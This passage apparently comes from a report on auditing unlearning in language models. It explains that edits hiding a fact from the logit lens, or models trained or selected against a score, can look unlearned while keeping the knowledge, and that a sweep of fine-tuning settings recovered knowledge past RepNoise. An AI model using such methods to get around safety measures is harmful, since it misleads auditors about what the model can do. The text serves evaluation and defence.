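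Patil and colleagues' lens-targeted edits failed in a similar way, since rewording the prompt still recovered answers that the logit lens no longer showed. A score measures only a few of the many ways a fact can affect a model. Before anyone trains against the score, those few effects may rise and fall with the rest. But training against it rewards any change that lowers it, and hiding the fact from one lens may take a smaller change than removing the fact.

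A developer who trains against a measure therefore needs a different one to judge the result. The same applies, less strongly, to a developer who makes hundreds of unlearned models and releases the one with the lowest J-Access, because some models will score low by luck or for reasons other than having lost the fact. Auditors should ask which measures the developer used in training or selection, and give those measures little weight.

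Developers can train against relearning as well. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, they brought accuracy back to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor who tried only one or two settings might have concluded the knowledge was gone.
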